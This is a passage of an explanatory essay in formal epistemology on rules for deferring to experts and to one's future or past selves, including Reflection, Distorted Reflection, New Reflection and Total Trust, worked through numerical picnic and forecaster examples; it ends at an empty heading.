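# Formal rules for deferring to experts and future selves, and whether they extend to values

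## What does it mean to defer to an expert by a formal rule?

In formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief using probability theory, deferring to an expert means setting one's own degrees of belief by the expert's according to an exact rule. People often defer informally to doctors, pilots and weather forecasts, but a formal rule specifies how confident one should be in a claim, given how confident the expert is. The expert can be a person or any other source whose opinions or probabilities should guide one's own. *Deference Done Right*, a paper comparing such rules, lists highly rational agents, objective chances and one's own future opinions among the candidates.

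### Credence, utility and desirability

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. Suppose Nora is planning a picnic and thinks tomorrow is equally likely to be any of thirty kinds of day. The barometer falls on ten of them, and it rains on seven of those ten. The barometer holds steady on the other twenty, and it rains on two of those. It rains on nine of the thirty in total, so her credence in rain, C(rain), is 0.3, and her credence in a dry day is 0.7.

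A conditional credence is a credence on a supposition. The definition is a quotient:

C(A | B) = C(A and B) / C(B).

Nora's credence in rain, given that the barometer falls, is 7/30 divided by 10/30, which is 0.7. If she then learns that the barometer has fallen, and nothing else, then under the standard theory she should adopt 0.7 as her new credence in rain. Philosophers call this conditionalizing.

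Utility, written u, measures how much an agent values a complete outcome, one that specifies everything she cares about. Suppose Nora assigns a utility of 10 to a dry picnic, 0 to a wet one and 6 to a day at home. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by how likely each is. At her present credences, the picnic has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than the 6 for staying home, so she should go.

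Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability and decision, generalised this average so that it applies to any proposition and not just to options. The desirability of A, written V(A), is the average utility of the outcomes in which A is true, weighted by credence *given A*:

V(A) = the sum, over all outcomes w, of C(w | A) × u(w).

Conditioning on a piece of news can change its value. Suppose a friend decides whether the picnic goes ahead, and calls it off whenever the barometer falls. If Nora hears that the picnic is on, she can infer that the barometer is steady, which makes the probability of a dry day 0.9. V(the picnic is on) is therefore 9, where the plain average gave 7. Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, so even events that nobody chooses, such as rain, have a desirability.

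### The expert rule

Write C for the credences of the person who defers and P for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be. The rule is

C(A | P(A) = x) = x.

One's credence in A should be x on the supposition that the expert's credence in A is x. If Nora treats the local forecaster as an expert about rain and he announces 0.7, her credence in rain rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The picnic's expected utility then drops to 3, so she does better to stay home.

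Nora's 0.3 still matters before she hears the forecast, because the rule requires it to equal the average forecast she expects. Suppose the forecaster has read the barometer and will announce 0.7 if it fell and 0.1 if it held. Nora gives the first announcement a credence of 1/3 and the second 2/3, so the average forecast she expects is 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.3, which matches her current credence. *On Individual Risk* (2014), an essay on what the probability of a single event could mean, concludes from this that merely knowing an expert exists should not change the odds one offers now, and that only hearing the expert's number can.

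The best-known example treats objective chance as the expert. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, David Lewis argued that there are real chances in the world, such as the chance that a given tritium atom decays within a year, and that they constrain reasonable credence through what he called the Principal Principle. Given that the chance of A at a time is x, one's credence in A should be x, provided any other evidence one has is "admissible". Lewis explained this restriction with a coin due to be tossed at noon. Someone sure that the chance of heads is 50% should have credence 0.5 in heads, even after learning that the coin has come up heads 86 times in 100, if she somehow remains sure of the 50% chance. That record is admissible because it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. If a fairly reliable witness reports that afternoon that the coin fell heads, her credence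 should be close to 1, although the chance just before noon was still 50%. The report is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly.

A person who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. In Lewis's example, a person has credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50%, 0.22 that it is 35% and 0.51 that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

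Other instances of the rule replace P with the credences that one's evidence really supports or, under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, with the credences one will hold later. With human experts, the rule usually has to be limited to a subject. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deference Done Better* that one defers to the forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Even this limit is rough. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) passes on the worry that any sort of evidence might bear on the weather, so a person who defers about the weather may end up deferring on how to read evidence of any kind.

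The version above concerns the expert's credence in one proposition at a time. A second version conditions on the expert's entire set of credences: given that P is a particular function p, one's credence in A should be p(A). The two versions can differ, as was found by Haim Gaifman, the logician whose 1988 work supplied the term "expert" in this sense, though Elga later took them to be equivalent in ordinary cases. Suppose Nora gives a credence of 1/3 to each of three possibilities arranged in a circle. Whichever one is actual, the expert splits his credence evenly between it and the next one round the circle. He therefore gives the first possibility 1/2 if either the first or the third is actual, and 0 if the second is. If Nora supposes only that his credence in the first is 1/2, she has two equally likely cases left and arrives at 1/2 herself, as the rule requires. The same check succeeds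 for every other proposition. But if she learns all of his credences, half on the first and half on the second, she can work out that the first is actual and should be certain of it, while he is not. *Local and global deference* (2023) proves that, in a good sense, Gaifman's example is the only case where the two versions differ. It involves an expert who does not know that he is the expert, which causes problems well beyond this example.

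### More data or better judgment

The reason to follow the expert rule depends on what makes the expert an expert. Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), distinguished a "database expert", who counts as an expert simply because she has more information, from an "analyst expert", who is better at working out what information supports. Elga makes nearly the same distinction between deferring to a person's information and deferring to her judgment.

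For a database expert, the rule follows from probability theory alone. Suppose the forecaster starts with exactly Nora's credences and then conditionalizes on the barometer reading. If he announces 0.7, the barometer must have fallen, and Nora's credence in rain given a fall was already 0.7. By adopting his credence, she adopts the one she would have reached had she looked. (If several readings would lead him to announce the same number, her credence given each of them is that number, and so is the average.) *On Individual Risk* stresses that this kind of expertise is personal, since someone who started with different credences has no such reason to adopt the forecaster's. It is also easy to acquire, since a dozen people who have each seen something different can all be experts for Nora at once and hold a dozen different credences in rain.

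No such proof exists for deferring to an analyst. Nora may think that the forecaster reads a pressure chart better than she does, in which case she could not have reached his number from the same chart. Her reason to defer is her belief in his skill, which she can lose. Elga gives the example of a forecaster who has plenty of good meteorological data but is visibly drunk. Nobody should adopt that forecaster's credences.

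The reverse case calls for a different formula. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, while the forecaster, who knows nothing about it, puts rain at 5%. Copying the 5% would throw away the most relevant fact in the case, and ignoring the forecaster would throw away his skill. What Elga should adopt is the credence the forecaster would have if he knew about the seeding. With E for the evidence that the deferring person has and the expert lacks, the amended rule is

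C(A | the expert's credences are p) = p(A | E).

Under the amended rule, someone who knows that the clouds have been seeded adopts a credence of 0.6 in rain if that is the forecaster's credence in rain given seeding. If the expert already knows the evidence E, conditioning on it changes nothing, and the amended rule reduces to the second version of the expert rule. Elga calls an advisor whose conditional credences are adopted this way a guru and keeps "expert" for the simpler case. The idea goes back to a 1994 repair of the Principal Principle by Hall and others. Applying the rule takes more than a forecast, because one cannot tell from a single announced number what the expert would think on learning something new. One has to ask him or know his methods well enough to work it out.

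### Complete deference and weighing evidence

Everything so far describes complete deference, in which the expert's credence (amended if need be) becomes one's own. The statistician Dennis Lindley made this a definition: according to the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008), he counted an expert as "probability calibrated" if the decision-maker adopts the expert's opinion for her own. The alternative is to treat the announcement as one more piece of evidence, like a reading from an instrument of known reliability. Suppose Nora thinks a less skilled forecaster announces 0.7 before half of all rainy days and before a quarter of dry ones. Bayes' theorem, the formula for turning such rates into a new credence, gives

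C(rain | he announces 0.7) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46.

She moves towards him without arriving, and her starting credence of 0.3 still shows in the result.

Deferring completely to an expert and treating his announcement as evidence are formally less opposed than they sound. The good forecaster announces 0.7 exactly when the barometer falls, which happens on seven of the nine rainy kinds of day and three of the twenty-one dry ones. By Bayes' theorem, those rates give a probability of rain of exactly 0.7. Complete deference is the special case in which one's view of the expert's reliability makes his announcement strong enough evidence to bring one to exactly his number. It can stop being right when a second expert speaks. If two forecasters each announce 0.7 after reading the same barometer, Nora should stay at 0.7. If they used separate instruments with independent errors,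 each as informative as the barometer, the two announcements together should take her to about 0.93.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If he heard that the forecaster was confident of snow, he would become confident of snow too, but if he heard that the forecaster was confident of a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that the forecaster had gone crazy. The expert rule, taken literally, requires deference in both cases. For advisors a person trusts only in part, Elga proposes starting from the credence the person had in the disputed claim before thinking it through, conditional on the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Even if they are equally good at arithmetic, the first friend can still favour her own answer, because she would have said beforehand that if another person's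 answer struck her as absurd, that person had probably made the mistake.

This method requires some questions that the dispute doesn't affect, and Elga points out that moral and political disputes often leave very few. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and when treatment may be withheld. Ann's opinion of Beth's judgment depends on those related questions. Elga argues that if Ann sets them all aside, there is no fact about how reliable she considers Beth to be. People can check a weather forecaster's record without agreeing about values, but it is much less clear what they could use to check a moral advisor's reliability.

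Elga still treats "abortion is permissible" as a claim in which one can have a credence. Wanting something is a different state, and the expert rule does not apply to it. Nora combines the forecaster's credences with her own utilities. Dorst and colleagues also understand deference this way, as a preference for making decisions with the expert's opinions in place of one's own, and the picnic example supports their view. If Nora decides using her own credences, she goes and expects a utility of 7. If she decides using whatever credences the forecaster turns out to have, she stays at home a third of the time for 6 and goes otherwise for 9, so she expects 8. The gain depends on the forecaster using her utilities. If he loved rain and chose by his own utilities, she might be better off deciding alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025)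 addresses this problem for AI systems whose values only roughly match those of the people they act for.

People often talk as if utilities can be mistaken too. Nora may suspect that she overrates picnics, and that her older self, or a friend who has been on many more, has a better idea of what a dry picnic is worth. The expert rule covers what she should believe about the rain when someone else knows better. Is there a similar rule for what she should want?

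## Why trust the opinions you will hold later?

Nora's older self may be a better judge of picnics than she is, but the rule that philosophers have for trusting an older self concerns belief only. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, proposed it in his 1984 paper *Belief and the Will* and named it Reflection. It is the expert rule with one's own later credences in the place of the expert's. If P stands for the credences a person will hold at some later time, then

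C(A | P(A) = r) = r.

Her credence in A, supposing that her later credence in A will be r, should be r. Her present credence must also match the average later credence she expects, just as it had to match the average forecast. So she should not expect, on average, to become more confident of something, because that expectation is already a reason to raise her credence now. Van Fraassen's version of the rule applies whether the later credence comes from new evidence or from a blow to the head.

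### The betting argument

Van Fraassen argued for the rule with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. The argument assumes that someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain is willing to buy or sell, for $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

Suppose Nora has another picnic planned for Saturday, and it is now Monday. She knows that she gets hopeful about the weather as a picnic approaches. She thinks it 50% likely that on Friday her credence in rain will be 0.4, and on the supposition that it will be, her present credence in rain is 0.6. Reflection requires that second number to be 0.4. A bookmaker who knows her credences can offer her three trades:

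1. On Monday he sells her a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if it rains on Saturday. If her credence on Friday is anything other than 0.4, he cancels the sale and refunds her.
2. Also on Monday, they make a side bet at even odds. She wins $0.10 if her Friday credence is 0.4 and loses $0.10 if it is not.
3. On Friday, if her credence is 0.4, he buys the ticket back for $0.40, which she now considers a fair price.

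| | Friday credence is 0.4 | Friday credence is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | −$0.20 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The weather makes no difference, because the bookmaker has his ticket back by Saturday. Without the side bet, Nora would lose $0.20 in one case and nothing in the other, and the side bet spreads that loss over both. In general, her loss equals the gap between the two prices multiplied by her credence that the later number will come up. If the gap ran the other way, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of every trade.

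*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) compares this argument for Reflection with a standard argument for conditionalizing. Both use the same trades, except that "Nora learns E" replaces "Nora's credence will be 0.4". Anyone who rejects the argument for Reflection therefore has to explain why the argument for conditionalizing still works. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) also applies the trades to something other than belief, using a boy who foresees a change in his exchange rate between blocks and marbles.

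### Deriving the rule from conditionalizing

For some people the rule follows without any bets. Suppose a person is sure that she will learn exactly one member of a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. She is also sure that she will conditionalize on it and forget nothing. On Friday evening, say, Nora will look at the sky and find it red, hazy or clear:

| Sky | Credence on Monday | Credence in rain, given that sky |
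|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Hazy | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clear | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If she conditionalizes, her Friday credence in rain will be 0.6 after a red or hazy sky and 0.1 after a clear one. To suppose on Monday that it will be 0.6 is just to suppose that the sky will be red or hazy, and so

C(rain | P(rain) = 0.6) = (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

This reasoning is general. Your later credence in A will be r in exactly those cells of the partition where your present credence in A, given the cell, is r. Your present credence in A, given that your later credence will be r, is a weighted average of your credences given those cells, so it is also r. Nora's Friday self is what Hall calls a database expert, someone to defer to because she has more information.

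The proof assumes that Nora is certain how she will update. If she conditionalizes perfectly all her life but suspects that she won't, her present credences give her no reason to follow the rule. Briggs reports that an earlier argument by van Fraassen, from conditionalizing to Reflection, missed this distinction between the opinions a person might really come to hold and those she thinks she might come to hold. The proof also assumes that Nora knows her own credences. Van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection and conditionalization*, comments on work by Michael Rescorla that relaxes this kind of assumption and asks how Reflection, conditionalizing and Dutch books are then related.

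The hopeful Nora of the betting argument fails the condition about updating. She expects to see the same sky and knows that a red or hazy one should bring her credence to 0.6, but she believes wishful thinking will leave it at 0.4. So her credence now, supposing that it will later be 0.4, is 0.6. This breaks the rule, yet it seems right.

### Future selves who know less or think worse

David Christensen published the best-known counterexample to Reflection in 1991. He imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who is certain that she is about to take it knows what her later credence will be, so Reflection requires her to be 99% confident now that she'll be able to fly, even though taking the drug is no evidence of that.

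William Talbott's example, from the same year, involves no drug and no bad reasoning. You are eating spaghetti for dinner. A year from now you will have forgotten this dinner, but you'll remember that you ate spaghetti at about 10% of your dinners, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. Your evidence then will support that credence, but it would be absurd to adopt it now, with the plate in front of you.

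The third and much older example is Ulysses. He believes that steering towards the Sirens' rocks would be a disaster, but also that once he hears the Sirens sing he will think the rocks mean peace and happiness. He has his sailors tie him to the mast because he doesn't trust that later opinion. On another reading, the song changes what he values rather than what he believes.

Frank Arntzenius found a case in which the later person has not even forgotten anything. Monks take you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on a coin toss. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. You are on the mountain path, so you are certain how the coin landed. When you arrive, your memories will be accurate, but you won't be able to tell them from the false ones you would have had if you'd gone by sea, so you'll be only 50% confident that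 you came by the mountains.

### Van Fraassen's reply

By 1995 van Fraassen was arguing from what it takes to stand behind a way of forming opinions. He no longer relied on Dutch books, which he thought tied questions about opinion to an over-simple theory of decision. In his example, a weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m. and updates the forecast overnight for the 8 a.m. news. Someone reads his manual and finds that his procedures will give a figure below 20% whatever data come in overnight. The evening forecast is defective, because its users want the best available estimate of the morning one. A forecaster with any professional integrity would revise his procedures. Van Fraassen drew from this the General Reflection Principle: a person's current opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to have about it.

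This version also covers people whose credences are vague, such as someone who thinks only that rain is two to three times as likely as not. It still yields the 1984 rule for a person with precise credences who knows what they are. Consider a bet that Nora calls off unless her later credence in A is exactly x, and that otherwise gains her 1 − x if A is true and costs her x if A is false. When the time comes, she will consider the bet worth exactly zero, whatever her credence turns out to be. The range of her possible later estimates is therefore the single number zero, so her present estimate must be zero too, which means that

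(1 − x) × C(A and P(A) = x) − x × C(not-A and P(A) = x) = 0.

Rearranging this gives C(A | P(A) = x) = x.

The general principle doesn't remove the counterexamples by itself. If the only opinion you might have tomorrow is 99% confidence that you can fly, your present doubts lie outside the range of your possible later opinions. Van Fraassen's answer for forgotten meals is that a year later you should have an opinion about how often you ate the food, but a completely vague one about any particular day. That vague opinion rules nothing out, so your present certainty lies within it. Talbott's diner would probably object that 10% is a sensible credence to have about a dinner she can't remember.

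Van Fraassen responds to the cases of drugs and Sirens with a dilemma. Either the later state leaves the person with no opinions of her own, or she keeps some control over them. Death and coma are examples of the first kind, and van Fraassen also includes severe enough dysfunction and repeating under torture what the torturer dictates. Reflection doesn't apply to these cases because there are no later opinions to defer to. If she does keep some control, the right response to a predicted lapse is to commit to avoiding it. Van Fraassen imagines scientists who discover that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism. One of them, who isn't a materialist, learns that he will have the deficiency for the next five years. According to van Fraassen, this scientist should say that, having been warned, he will change his mind only for good reasons, rather than simply predict his conversion.

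This reply rests on a view of what people do when they state their credences. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on Reflection*, describe the rule as a linchpin of van Fraassen's "voluntarism", the view that people who state their own credences are making a commitment. The rival view, "descriptivism", holds that they are only describing themselves. Van Fraassen compares stating a credence to being asked, as the person in charge of a department's cookie fund, whether you will pocket some of the money. You are expected to say no, and it would be odd to give a probability. Similarly, someone who tells you that she is 60% confident of rain, and will be irrationally hopeful by Friday, has weakened the commitment she just made.

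I think this is a good answer to a mild bias. Nora knows that she gets hopeful, so on Friday she can raise her estimate by as much as hope lowered it.

The appeal to commitment works less well for LSQ, where the commitment would be worthless, and for forgetting, which nobody can promise not to do. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, evidently because he thought resolve was not enough. Van Fraassen himself raises an intermediate case, a diner who speaks confidently of driving home after two bottles of Bordeaux, and admits that the line is not sharp.

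Green and Hitchcock also describe a mildly idealized person, Rational Joe, who does obey Reflection. He sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he corrects the errors he notices and expects to err as often in one direction as in the other, so the average of his possible later credences is still right. Briggs replies that most people are not Joe. Giving even a small credence to a future lapse can break the rule, and admitting one's own fallibility hardly seems irrational.

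### Correcting for expected mistakes

Briggs instead writes the exceptions into the rule. Qualified Reflection requires C(A | P(A) = r) = r only of someone who is certain that she will update by conditionalizing and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. The sky example proved this rule, assuming that the possible evidence forms a partition and that the person knows her own credences and accepts conditionalizing as the right method. LSQ violates the first condition if it spoils the person's reasoning, and the second if it feeds her false evidence. The spaghetti dinner and the trip to Shangri-La violate the first condition, because the later person no longer uses everything the earlier one knew.

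Hardly anyone is certain of both things, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

C(A | P(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which she expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will support. For the hopeful Nora, D is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the formula returns the 0.6 that she started with. Patrick Maher's example of Persi the magician shows a smaller correction. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and otherwise he is guessing. He is so persuasive that if he says "heads" you will be certain of heads. His saying it really supports a credence of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so D is 0.05, and on the supposition that you will become certain you should now be 95% confident.

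Distorted Reflection, as Briggs calls this formula, follows from the laws of probability alone, but you can't apply it until you have worked out what the later evidence would support. It is useful because it shows how the correction varies. If no possible evidence could justify 99% confidence that you can fly, learning that you will have that confidence should not change your present credence. If some evidence could, such as God descending from the clouds to announce that you can fly, learning of your future confidence should raise your credence a little, and by less the more likely you are to take LSQ.

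Christensen's explanation of what went wrong with the bets was that Dutch books spread over time prove nothing, since a person's beliefs on Monday and on Friday need not agree any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because planning depends on one's earlier and later selves fitting together better than two strangers do. Briggs instead distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because her beliefs cannot all be true, whereas someone who believes that she holds both beliefs may be right about that and only doubts herself. In Briggs's view, the Dutch book against people who don't conditionalize exposes incoherence, while the one against people who break Reflection exposes self-doubt.

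Nora's losses fit this diagnosis. By her Monday credences, the two Monday bets are fair, but the Friday sale is a mistake because she would sell a ticket worth $0.60 for $0.40. She thinks she has a 50% chance of making that mistake, so she expects to lose $0.10, which is the amount the bookmaker collects. He profits from an error she has correctly predicted, and changing her Monday credences to match that error would not make her wiser.

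### Deferring to the past

If a later self can know less, then sometimes the earlier self should be the expert. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, calls van Fraassen's defence a "strange recourse", since it treats the person's epistemic self as having ceased to exist, and proposes a second rule for changes such as forgetting. Let C now be the credences of the person who has forgotten, and P the credences she had before. The rule is

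C(A | P = p) = p(A).

This rule has the same form as the expert rule, with your past self as the expert. A year after the dinner, Talbott's diner knows that on that evening she was either practically certain that she was eating spaghetti or practically certain that she wasn't. She gives a credence of 0.1 to having been certain of spaghetti, so the average of the credences she might have had, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, is about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. That is also her current credence that she ate spaghetti. If she finds a diary entry showing that she was certain of spaghetti, she should become certain again. Spohn's own example is a person who breaks the rule by guessing that his dentist's appointment is on Wednesday while thinking that yesterday he was quite sure it was on Tuesday.

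Spohn combines the two directions into one principle, that you should defer to whichever of two states of opinion you take to be superior. If you expect to be confused tomorrow, you keep today's credence even on the supposition that tomorrow's will be different. This is also the sane answer to Christensen's question about flying. Spohn argues that you can always judge which state is superior for a single change, because opinions are judged by one standard, truth. He contrasts this with the question of what kind of person to be, where there are many standards and often no clear ranking.

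Changes that are partly good and partly bad remain a problem. Someone might learn that he is meeting the president on Friday and in the same moment forget that he had promised that hour to the vice-president. Spohn treats this as a favourable change and an unfavourable one, and admits that he has no general rule for such sequences. He suggests that the person should trust the state he would have reached if he had learned about the meeting without forgetting the promise. In Persi's case, that is the 95% confidence of someone who hears the magician's report and weighs it properly, the same number that Briggs's formula gives.

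### Which later opinions qualify

In these cases, the later opinion deserves trust when it is a rational response to more evidence. Both conditions are needed, since the person persuaded by Persi has more evidence than before but handles it badly, while the traveller in Shangri-La handles his evidence perfectly but has less than before.

The rule can be demanding when you are sure that your future evidence will be true and that you will weigh it correctly. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs accepts that she should doubt her hypothesis now, even though it seems that she should stand by it until the contrary evidence arrives. A reliable prediction that good evidence will count against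 a hypothesis is itself evidence against it. If she is sure of both conditions, then her confidence in the hypothesis, supposing that the coming evidence will lower it to 1%, should be 1% now.

The condition is harder to apply when a person's standards for weighing evidence will change. Briggs imagines an agnostic deciding whether to enrol at William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. She is 90% confident that studying there would make her a theist. If she thinks the university would distort her judgment, her expected conversion is no evidence that God exists. If she thinks it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence that she has been missing, she should follow Reflection. If she expects some of each, she has to correct for the part she distrusts, as with Persi. The rule doesn't determine which of these descriptions is right, so she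 has to judge the university by the standards she has before she enrols.

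## How can you defer to an expert who doubts herself?

The rules so far suit an expert who knows that she is the one to follow, but real experts often don't know this. A good forecaster may suspect that a colleague reads the charts better. Philosophers call an expert modest if she is not certain that she is the expert, or more exactly, if she gives some claim a credence of t without being certain that t is the expert's credence in it. Even objective chances can be modest. On theories where the chances depend on the whole pattern of events, there may be some chance of a future that would have made the present chances different.

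Suppose that one of two forecasters, Bob and Carol, is better than the other, and Nora wants to treat the better one as her expert, whichever that is. P now stands for the better one's credences. Nora knows both forecasters' credences, and Bob's credence that he is the better one is 0.8. If Nora supposes that Bob is the expert, the expert rule requires her to adopt all of his credences, including the 0.8. But the laws of probability require her credence that Bob is the expert, supposing that he is, to be 1, so she cannot obey both.

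The single-proposition version of the rule has the same problem. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines that you are split evenly on whether you or Imani is the expert, while Imani is certain that she is. Suppose that the expert's credence that Imani is the expert is 0.5. Under the rule, your credence should be 0.5 too. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be you, and your credence that she is the expert should drop to 0.

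One could reply that an expert worth following would have no such doubts. Dorst's answer starts from disagreement. You and a colleague, Disa, look at two spoons, and you become 70% confident that the top one is longer. You know that you share all the relevant evidence, and then you learn that Disa is less confident. If you had been certain that the evidence supported 70%, you would conclude that Disa had misread it, and her opinion would tell you nothing about the spoons. Most philosophers think her opinion should lower your confidence at least a little. If they are right, you should have been less than certain of what your evidence supported. (Some think that a person who read the evidence correctly should ignore Disa, and they can resist the argument.)

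### New Reflection

The most popular repair is the amended rule for an expert who lacks some of your evidence. When Nora supposes that Bob is the expert, she supposes something that Bob himself doesn't know. So she should adopt the credences that he would have if he learned it:

C(A | P = p) = p(A | P = p).

This rule is called New Reflection. Conditional on Bob being the expert, his credence that he is the expert is 1, so the contradiction disappears. When the expert has no such doubts, New Reflection gives the same answers as the old rule.

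The problem with New Reflection is that it puts almost no limit on what the expert thinks before she learns that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show this with two possible worlds and an expert who, in each world, gives 0.8 to the other. In Nora's case, Bob and Carol would both doubt themselves too much. Each gives 0.8 to the other's being better, and Nora gives 0.5 to each. If Nora and Bob both suppose that Bob is the expert, both become certain that he is better, so Nora obeys New Reflection. Yet she knows that the expert, whoever it is, favours the wrong person.

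Deferring in this way can leave Nora worse off than choosing for herself. Suppose she has to hire a forecaster for the summer. Hiring the better one has a utility of 10 for her, hiring the worse one 0, and hiring neither 6. Choosing for herself, she would hire neither, since either forecaster has an expected utility of only 5. Suppose instead that Bob and Carol each write down what they would do with Nora's utilities, and an agency that has seen their records acts on the better one's answer. If Bob is better, he writes "Carol", and if Carol is better, she writes "Bob". Either way, Nora ends up with the worse forecaster and gets 0.

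The diffident pair also passes the expected-forecast test. Nora expects the expert's credence in Bob to average 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which equals her own credence.

### Total Trust

The rule that Dorst and colleagues propose instead concerns estimates. A person's estimate of a quantity X, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, is the average of the values X might have, weighted by her credences. Write E_C(X) for the deferring person's estimate and E_P(X) for the expert's, whatever it is. Total Trust is the rule that

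E_C(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

If you learn that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. This rule also covers credences, because a person's credence in A is her estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false.

Dorst explains that a threshold works where an exact number fails because the expert's credences should go up and down with the truth. Learning that her credence in A is exactly 0.5 can be evidence against A if it rules out a higher number, as it rules out 1 in the Imani case. Learning that her credence is *at least* 0.5 can only rule out lower numbers, so it can never be evidence against A. The rule also works in reverse, so if you learn that the expert's estimate is at most t, yours should be at most t. But the two halves together don't imply the old rule. In the Imani case,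 you are at least 50% confident on learning that the expert is at least 50% confident, and at most 50% confident on learning that she is at most 50% confident, yet your credence is 0 on learning both.

Now let Bob and Carol be good judges of themselves, though still modest ones:

| If the expert is | Nora's credence | Expert's credence in Bob | Expert's credence in Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
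| Carol | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose a quantity is 10 if Bob is better and 0 if Carol is. The expert's estimate of it is 8 if Bob is the expert and 1 if Carol is. For a threshold of 1 or less, Nora learns nothing from hearing that the estimate reaches it, and her own estimate stays at 5, which is above the threshold. For a threshold above 1 and up to 8, she learns that Bob is the expert, and her estimate rises to 10. The expert's estimate never exceeds 8, so there are no other cases to check. The same steps work for every quantity, because the expert always gives more credence to the truth than Nora does. So Nora totally trusts this expert, although she would break the old rule by becoming certain that Bob is better when he is only 80% confident of it.

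The test of the expected forecast also gets this pair wrong. It accepts the expert who is always wrong about who is better and rejects the one who is always nearly right. Nora expects the nearly right expert's credence in Bob to be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, which differs from her own credence of 0.5.

### Letting the expert decide

With this second pair, Nora is right to hand over the hiring. Bob would expect 8 from hiring himself and Carol would expect 9 from hiring herself, so the better forecaster always gets the job and Nora gets 10.

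The expert's modesty can still lead to mistakes. Suppose the agency offers a bet that gives Nora 10 if Carol is better and costs her 2 if Bob is. Bob would accept it for her, since by his probabilities her expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. If he is the expert, Nora loses 2. But she would have accepted the bet herself, with an expected gain of 4, so letting him decide leaves her no worse off.

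Dorst and colleagues prove that this holds in general. You totally trust an expert if and only if, for any finite set of options, you expect at least as much utility from letting the expert choose as from choosing any option yourself. One direction of the proof is short. If Total Trust fails, then for some X and t, your estimate of X is below t even on the supposition that the expert's is at least t. We can then pick a fixed sum just under t so that the expert, choosing between X and the sum, takes X exactly when her estimate is at least t. In those cases you expect X to be worth less than the sum, so you would rather take the sum every time than let her choose.

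The rule has to cover every quantity, because agreement about propositions is not enough. Dorst had earlier proposed a principle called Trust, which applies the threshold idea to credences and conditional credences, and he had conjectured that it was equivalent to letting the expert decide. A computer search by his later co-authors turned up a counterexample, with three worlds and a bet:

| World | Nora's credence | Expert's credences in worlds 1, 2 and 3 | The bet pays | Expert's estimate of the bet |
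|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 | 0.6 |

Nora satisfies Trust here. But the expert will take the bet in every world, and Nora estimates its value at −0.26, so she would rather decline it.

Because nobody could check every possible bet, Dorst and colleagues also found an equivalent test that uses only credences. Each candidate's credences must be a weighted average of what she would think on learning that she is the expert and what the other candidates she takes seriously think. The deferring person's credences must be an average of the candidates'. Bob's 0.8 in himself passes, because it lies between the 1 he would have on learning that he is the expert and Carol's 0.1. Carol passes for the same reason, and Nora's 0.5 passes because it lies between 0.1 and 0.8. If Nora had started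 out 95% confident in Bob, she could not have totally trusted this expert, because she would have given Carol only 0.05 while knowing that the expert gave Carol at least 0.2. The diffident Bob fails the test, since his 0.2 does not lie between 1 and the diffident Carol's 0.8.

An expert can satisfy Trust despite a great deal of self-doubt. Dorst shows that Trust lets a person be almost evenly split over any number of candidates for the right credence in a claim. But these doubts restrict her other opinions. If her credence in a claim is 0.1, her credence that the right credence is 0.9 or more can be at most 1/9. If she is certain of something, she must be certain that the expert is certain of it.

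### Free information

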